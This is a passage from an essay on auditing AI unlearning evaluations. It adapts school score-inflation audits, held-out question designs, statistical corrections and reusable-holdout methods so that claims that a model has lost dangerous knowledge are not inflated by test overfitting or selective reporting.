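But making a test public also lets outsiders find its mistakes. Because WMDP is public, O'Brien and colleagues could discover that many of its questions can be answered from the answer choices alone. In a secret test, the same flaw might have gone unnoticed for years and made models seem to retain knowledge they had lost. Secrecy also prevents anyone from repeating the best-known audit of American school test scores.

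One compromise is for an outside reviewer to see everything and tell the public how much the hidden part mattered. In METR (2026), a March review of Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, the reviewers had non-public evidence and assessed the redactions as well as the argument. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. Readers of that statement have to judge whether METR is competent and honest, instead of whether four companies are hiding something important.

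The statement is much less reassuring when most of the important evidence is missing, as it was in November, because the reader has to trust the reviewer about both the conclusion and the evidence behind it. For a removal test, a second reviewer whom the developer didn't choose, with the same access to the hidden questions and answers, could at least show whether another expert would reach the same conclusion.

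## How should a held-out check be built, and how long does it last?

Outside reviewers can confirm that a developer reported a test honestly, but somebody still has to write questions that the loop hasn't already trained the model to fail. For schools, Koretz and Béguin proposed a "self-monitoring assessment", a high-stakes test that includes audit questions. Separate audit tests are often unavailable (NAEP covers only three grades, and not every year), and pupils who know that a test doesn't count may not try. When both kinds of question are in the same test, a difference in effort is much less likely to explain a gap in scores between them.

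### Content questions and style questions

A content audit question covers something important that the ordinary test leaves out, such as a curriculum standard that has never been tested. A style audit question covers a familiar topic in an unfamiliar way. For Pythagoras's theorem, it might have an answer that isn't a whole number and allow a calculator. Content questions are meant to detect reallocation, and style questions to detect coaching.

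Style can matter even when the mathematics stays the same. Koretz and Béguin cite an experiment with questions from the GRE, an American graduate school entrance exam. Examinees generally found a close copy of a question easier than one with the same mathematics in a different style.

To write audit questions, an examiner first has to decide what the score should mean, then compare several years of tests to see what recurs and what is missing. Test-preparation books help because they show which patterns teachers probably know about. Repetition is easy to spot when the tests are side by side, but omissions are harder to notice because the examiner has to keep the whole subject in mind. An auditor of unlearning would have the same trouble. Anyone can see that every answer on a test is a letter from A to D, but only an expert in the field would notice that no question covers a particular dangerous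 technique.

Koretz and Béguin considered making the whole test unpredictable but thought it impractical, because it would require too many new questions and make scores hard to compare from year to year.

### Audit questions from the start, or later?

To describe what an audit should detect, they use a standard model of test answers. The probability that pupil *j* answers question *i* correctly is

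P = γ_i + (1 − γ_i) / (1 + exp(−α_i(θ_j − β_i))).

Here θ is the pupil's proficiency, β is the question's difficulty, α is how sharply the question separates stronger pupils from weaker ones, and γ is the chance of guessing correctly, about 0.25 with four choices. If pupils really improve, θ rises and they do better on all the questions. If they have only prepared for the test, they do better on the ordinary questions but not on the audit questions, and no single value of θ fits both results. The ordinary questions then appear to have become easier, so their estimated β falls. In capability removal the shift is in the opposite direction, and the loop's own questions appear to have become harder while audit questions on the same subject have not.

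This comparison requires knowing how difficult the two kinds of question were, relative to each other, before anyone prepared for the test. That creates a dilemma over when to introduce the audit questions. Koretz and Béguin describe five designs:

| When the audit questions appear | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| From the first year, the same ones each time | Their original difficulty is known | Teachers may learn to expect them, and examiners don't yet know what teachers will exploit |
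| Several sets tried in the first year, then used in rotation | Harder to prepare for | Examiners still have to write them early |
| After a few years | Examiners can aim at patterns that teachers have noticed | Inflation from before they appeared can't be measured directly |
| Some at the start and more later | The first set can put the later ones on the same scale | Takes up more of the test, and assumes the first set has stayed free of inflation |
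| Later, with pupils elsewhere taking both kinds | Puts both kinds on one scale at any time | Expensive, and those pupils may not try or may have learned a different curriculum |

Waiting is a problem because testing agencies compare one year with another by repeating some old questions and treating any improvement on them as real. If teachers have prepared pupils for questions of that kind, the inflated scores become part of the scale, and a new audit question will look harder than it is. An agency can still check whether the gap between ordinary and audit questions is wider in some schools than in others. A study of Kentucky's tests did something similar with new and reused questions. In three of four mathematics comparisons, schools with larger gains did somewhat worse on the new questions relative to the reused ones, but there was no such pattern in reading.

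A developer who has kept a copy of the original model can avoid most of this dilemma. An auditor can study the loop's test and training data, write questions that differ from both, and give them to the original model to measure how hard they were before unlearning. The auditor should settle the questions and the answer key before seeing how the unlearned model does, to avoid favouring questions that give an expected result.

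### The trials in New York

Koretz, Jennings and colleagues (2016) describe the first three trials of the idea in *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments*. They chose New York State's mathematics tests because the inflation there was already well known. Over the first three years of the testing programme, the average eighth-grade score rose nearly seven times as much as the state's NAEP score did over a four-year period spanning those years. State officials had publicly called the results misleading and promised to make the tests less predictable. The trials were meant to test whether audit questions could detect this inflation, not to measure it.

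In the first trial, the researchers put six audit questions into each version of a separate statewide test used to try out new material. The samples were small, and the pupils may not have tried very hard. The second trial used the real tests in fourth, seventh and eighth grade, but the state allowed at most four audit questions per pupil. The third trial was unplanned. New York had lengthened its tests and added questions on standards it had never tested before, and the researchers used those as the audit questions. This gave them far more pupils and more audit questions per pupil, but they could not choose the questions.

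Because the audit questions were added years after the tests began, a gap between scores on the two kinds of question couldn't by itself prove inflation. The audit questions might just have been harder. Koretz and colleagues therefore looked at where the gap was widest. They focused on pupils who had scored up to three points below the "proficient" mark the year before, because schools under pressure have the most to gain from preparing these pupils for the test.

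In fourth grade, the gap was significantly wider for these pupils in all seven test versions that the researchers kept after screening. In six of the seven, the probability of a difference that large arising by chance was below one in 1,000. The result was similar for the newly tested standards, where the gap was also wider for pupils from low-income families, but only by about a third as much.

The trials were less successful in the higher grades. With so few audit questions, each pupil's gap was mostly noise. The researchers kept any version in which the gap had a reliability of at least 0.05, on a scale where 1 means no error, and some versions fell below even that. Most of the seventh-grade audit questions were barely harder than the ordinary ones, so they probably weren't different enough to work as audits. The researchers had kept many of the style changes small to avoid making questions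 harder for unrelated reasons.

The newly tested standards also failed as an audit in one of the two higher grades. The state seemed to have made the rest of that test less predictable, which left little difference between the ordinary and audit questions. A gap of zero between scores on the two sets can therefore mean that scores aren't inflated, or only that the questions are too similar. An auditor needs evidence that the audit questions can detect inflation before concluding from a zero gap that there is none. The auditor could get this evidence by training a model to fail only the ordinary questions and checking that the audit questions reveal this.

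### Experiments instead of audit questions?

Briggs (2010) objected to audit items in a comment titled *Validate High Stakes Inferences by Designing Good Experiments, Not Audit Items*. His objection is reasonable. In the New York trials, pupils just below the pass mark may differ from other pupils in ways unrelated to test preparation, so a wider gap among them is only indirect evidence of inflation. Randomly assigning schools to different amounts of pressure would provide more convincing evidence, but few school systems would agree to it.

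An AI developer can assign *concepts* at random without anyone's agreement. The developer can draw lots to decide which concepts the loop may target and which it must leave alone, then measure the result with audit questions. Work on unlearning can therefore use both Briggs's experiments and Koretz and Béguin's audit questions.

*Issues With Self-Monitoring Assessments*, a comment by Sinharay, Haberman and Zwick (2010), covers subjects including cheating and computerised adaptive testing, in which a computer chooses each pupil's next question from a large pool according to the answers so far. When the pool is big and varied enough, pupils have no fixed test to prepare for. Building such a pool would be easier for models than for schools, since a language model can write thousands of questions for little money and both copies of the tested model can answer all of them. However, a large pool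 from a single writer may still repeat that writer's habits and omissions.

Self-monitoring assessments also face a political problem. According to Koretz and Béguin, everyone in the American system wants the largest possible gains, and in the short run an audit can only leave those gains unchanged or make them look smaller. They conclude that adopting such assessments would require a change of policy or an independent third party. A developer with a removal score to announce has the same reason to avoid a held-out check.

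### A design for capability removal

The New York researchers matched many of their style questions with ordinary questions on the same content, so that a gap would be easier to explain. An audit of unlearning can do the same thing by changing one feature at a time:

| Audit questions | Concept | Source | Format | What a gap would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | Same | Same | Same | The model has learned to fail particular questions |
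| New source | Same | New | Same | Removal covers only one account of the subject |
| New format | Same | Same | New | Removal depends on how the question is asked |
| New concept | Withheld | Same | Same | Removal is limited to the concepts the loop targeted |

A withheld concept has to be kept out of both the loop's tests and its training data; leaving out some questions is not enough. If a developer withholds phishing, for example, the loop must not test for it, the data writer must not receive its name or description, and someone has to check that texts about other concepts don't explain it in passing.

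The auditor gives every question to the model before and after unlearning. If O is accuracy on the operational questions and A is accuracy on the audit questions, the audit difference is

D = (O_before − O_after) − (A_before − A_after).

Suppose the operational score falls from 62% to 28% while the score on withheld concepts falls from 60% to 47%. D is then 34 − 13 = 21 points. A D of zero would mean that both scores fell by the same amount.

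D can mislead if the two sets of questions start at different levels. When operational questions start at 60% and audit questions at 45%, complete removal lowers the first score by 35 points but the second by only 20, because both stop at the 25% expected from guessing. D would be 15 even though nothing was inflated. It is safer to compare the share of each margin over chance that disappeared:

D_share = (O_before − O_after) / (O_before − 25) − (A_before − A_after) / (A_before − 25).

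In the first example, this is 34/37 − 13/35, or about 92% removed on the operational test and 37% on the withheld concepts. The formula becomes unstable if a starting score is close to 25%, so audit questions that the original model can't answer are of little use. Neither version of D can detect a model that is simply broken, because it would fail both kinds of question, so the audit also needs harmless questions close to each concept.

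An auditor who wants to measure all of the unlearning can use the original model as the "before" copy. UNCD-Agent starts with an ordinary round of unlearning, so using the copy saved after that round would isolate what the loop added.

Measuring an audit difference also takes a lot of questions, because D combines the errors in four scores. Suppose there are 357 questions of each kind and both scores fall from about 60% to 30%. If the errors in the four scores are independent, the standard error of D is about 5 points. It will be somewhat smaller if the model tends to get the same questions right both times. With a standard error of 5 points, the audit would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 12 points. To have the same chance of detecting a 5-point difference, it would need about 2,200 questions of each kind.

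Even thousands of questions can't make up for having too few concepts. If removal typically varies by 15 points from one concept to another, an average over three withheld concepts has a standard error of almost 9 points, no matter how many questions test each one. With 14 concepts, the standard error is 4 points.

Withholding dangerous concepts from the removal training leaves them in the model, and nobody should deliberately release a model in that state. One answer is to rotate the concepts, much as Koretz and Béguin proposed rotating sets of audit questions. With UNCD's 14 concepts, a developer could run the loop seven times from the same starting copy, withholding a different pair each time, so that every concept serves once as an audit. The developer would then train the final model on all 14. The seven trial runs show how well the procedure carries over to concepts it hasn't targeted,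 which is the best available estimate of how the final model will do on dangerous skills missing from everybody's list. The developer can still audit the final model with fresh questions, new sources and new formats. This takes seven extra runs, which is probably practical for a small model but may not be for a large one.

### Choosing the lowest score

A held-out test loses some of its value when someone uses it to make a decision. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model with different settings, tests them all on the same held-out questions and releases the one with the lowest score. The test is no longer held out, because the developer used it to choose the model.

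The size of the resulting error is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose all 20 versions would score 30% on an endless supply of questions. With only 357 questions, the standard error of each score is

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 357) ≈ 2.43 percentage points.

If the errors are independent, the lowest of 20 scores will on average be about 1.87 standard errors below the true value. The developer can therefore expect the chosen version to score

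30 − 1.87 × 2.43 ≈ 25.5%,

which looks like guessing. On fresh questions the same version would average 30%, because it was never better than the other 19. Here is how the expected lowest score changes with the number of versions:

| Versions tested | Expected lowest score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% |
| 5 | 27.2% |
| 20 | 25.5% |
| 100 | 23.9% |
| 1,000 | 22.1% |

The damage grows more slowly as the number of versions increases. The first 20 versions do 4.5 points of damage, and the next 980 add another 3.4. Using more questions also helps, since the error shrinks with the square root of their number.

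A developer who wanted to check the chosen version would need a fresh set large enough to distinguish 30% from 25%. The usual standard allows a 5% risk of finding leftover knowledge in a model that is only guessing, and requires an 80% chance of finding it in a model that really scores 30%. The number of questions is then

n = [(1.645 × √(0.25 × 0.75) + 0.842 × √(0.30 × 0.70)) / 0.05]² ≈ 480.

This standard assumes that the model is guessing until the test shows otherwise, which is generous for dangerous knowledge. If the developer instead has to rule out a true score of 30%, the test needs about 500 questions. Under either standard, 25% may be too low a baseline if the answer choices contain clues. Distinguishing 27% from 25% under the first standard would take nearly 3,000 questions.

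Similarly, a developer who fails a final test, does more unlearning and tries again may eventually pass by chance. Suppose the developer needs a score of 27% or less on 357 questions, and the model's true score stays at 30%. The model has about an 11% chance of passing each time. If the errors are independent, ten attempts give it roughly a two-in-three chance of passing at least once. A final test should therefore come with a record of how many versions of the model have taken it.

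Companies test many versions in private. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes between two models' answers. They identified 27 private versions that Meta had tested there before it released Llama 4. They also submitted two identical copies of one model, and the copies received different scores. A company could therefore raise its score by entering the same model twice and keeping the better result.

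### A held-out set that can be used again

Computer scientists have looked for ways to slow this wear. The best-known method comes from *The Reusable Holdout* by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015). The analyst never sees the held-out data and can only send questions about it to a program, for example how accurate a given model is. The program works in three steps:

1. It calculates the answer on the training data and on the held-out data.
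2. If the two are close, it returns the answer from the *training* data, which tells the analyst almost nothing new about the held-out set.
3. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out answer with a little random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.

The threshold is also slightly random, so the analyst can't work out exactly where it is. When the budget runs out, the held-out set has to be retired.

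The method guarantees that, with high probability, every answer will be close to the true value in the population the data came from, even if the analyst chooses each question after seeing all the earlier answers. The held-out set needs to grow only with the logarithm of the total number of questions, and roughly with the square root of the number of times the two answers differ. Dwork and colleagues showed the effect in a simulation with random labels, where no method could truly do better than 50%. An analyst who repeatedly consulted an ordinary held-out set to choose variables reached an apparent accuracy of about 63% on it. With the reusable version, the reported accuracy stayed close to 50%.

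In a test-and-unlearn loop, the operational questions would take the place of the training data, and the audit questions would be the held-out set. A developer would see the operational score unless the audit score didn't match it. The formal guarantee requires thousands of questions even for an accuracy of 5 points, so it wouldn't cover a set of 357. It also assumes that both sets are random samples from the same population. This assumption holds for fresh questions of the same kind, but not for withheld concepts or new formats, which are deliberately different.

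A developer can use the basic idea without the full method. Whoever holds the audit questions could report only whether D is above an agreed limit. A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit, so the developer has much less to exploit than with a score for every concept.

### Does reuse do much harm in practice?

Machine learning researchers have reused the same public tests for years, with less damage than many people feared. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two heavily used collections of labelled images, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet one.

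The lower scores on the new tests don't seem to come from researchers fitting their models to the old ones. If they did, the most recent models should have lost the most. Instead, the models stayed in nearly the same order, and each point of improvement on an old test came with more than one point on the new one. Recht and colleagues think scores probably fell because the new images were a little harder.

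*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examined more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle. Competitors could check their progress repeatedly against one held-out set, while a second set, used only once, decided the winner. Scores on the two sets were usually close, and the researchers found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

Part of the explanation may be that competing models make similar mistakes, as Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) argue in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. The calculation with 20 versions assumed independent errors, but versions of one model that answer the same questions will tend to be lucky or unlucky together. If their errors have a correlation of 0.75, the expected advantage of the lowest score is half as large, and the chosen version would score about 27.7% instead of 25.5%.

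These results are fairly reassuring about choosing between versions, but less so about the absolute score, which is what matters for dangerous knowledge. A shift of 11 to 14 points can leave a ranking unchanged, but it might undermine a decision to release a model because it scores 27%.

### Choosing a model is different from writing its training data

The Kaggle competitors used their scores to decide which model to submit. A test-and-unlearn loop uses its scores to decide what to train on, which can do more damage for two reasons.

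The first is the amount of information that passes from the test to the model. Choosing one version out of 20 conveys at most log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits. Choosing one concept out of 14, as UNCD-Agent does, conveys at most 3.8 bits per round, so a single round is no worse than an ordinary choice among 20 versions. Over 50 rounds, the total could reach 190 bits. If the developer also told the data writer which of 357 questions the model still answers correctly, one round could convey up to 357 bits, one for each question.

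The second reason is that selection benefits only from luck. When a developer picks the lowest of 20 scores, the advantage comes from random error, so it is limited to a few points and shrinks as the test gets longer. Training changes the model itself, so the inflation from concentrating training on the tested concepts would be just as large on a test with ten times as many questions about them. The studies of image recognition and Kaggle provide little reassurance about this, because nobody in them was known to be writing new training data to match the test's results.

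A careful developer would keep at least two sets of audit questions. The first is for use during development and will become less reliable with use. The second stays sealed until the developer has chosen a final version, and its result should stand even if it is disappointing. If the developer goes back to work because of that result, the second set has become a development test, and the next final version will need a new sealed set.

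New questions and formats are fairly easy to supply, but concepts are harder to replace. When an audit finds that a model still knows a withheld dangerous concept, the developer can hardly leave that knowledge in place, so they add the concept to the forget set, and it can no longer serve as a clean audit of that model. A list of 14 concepts, used two at a time, would last for seven such audits.
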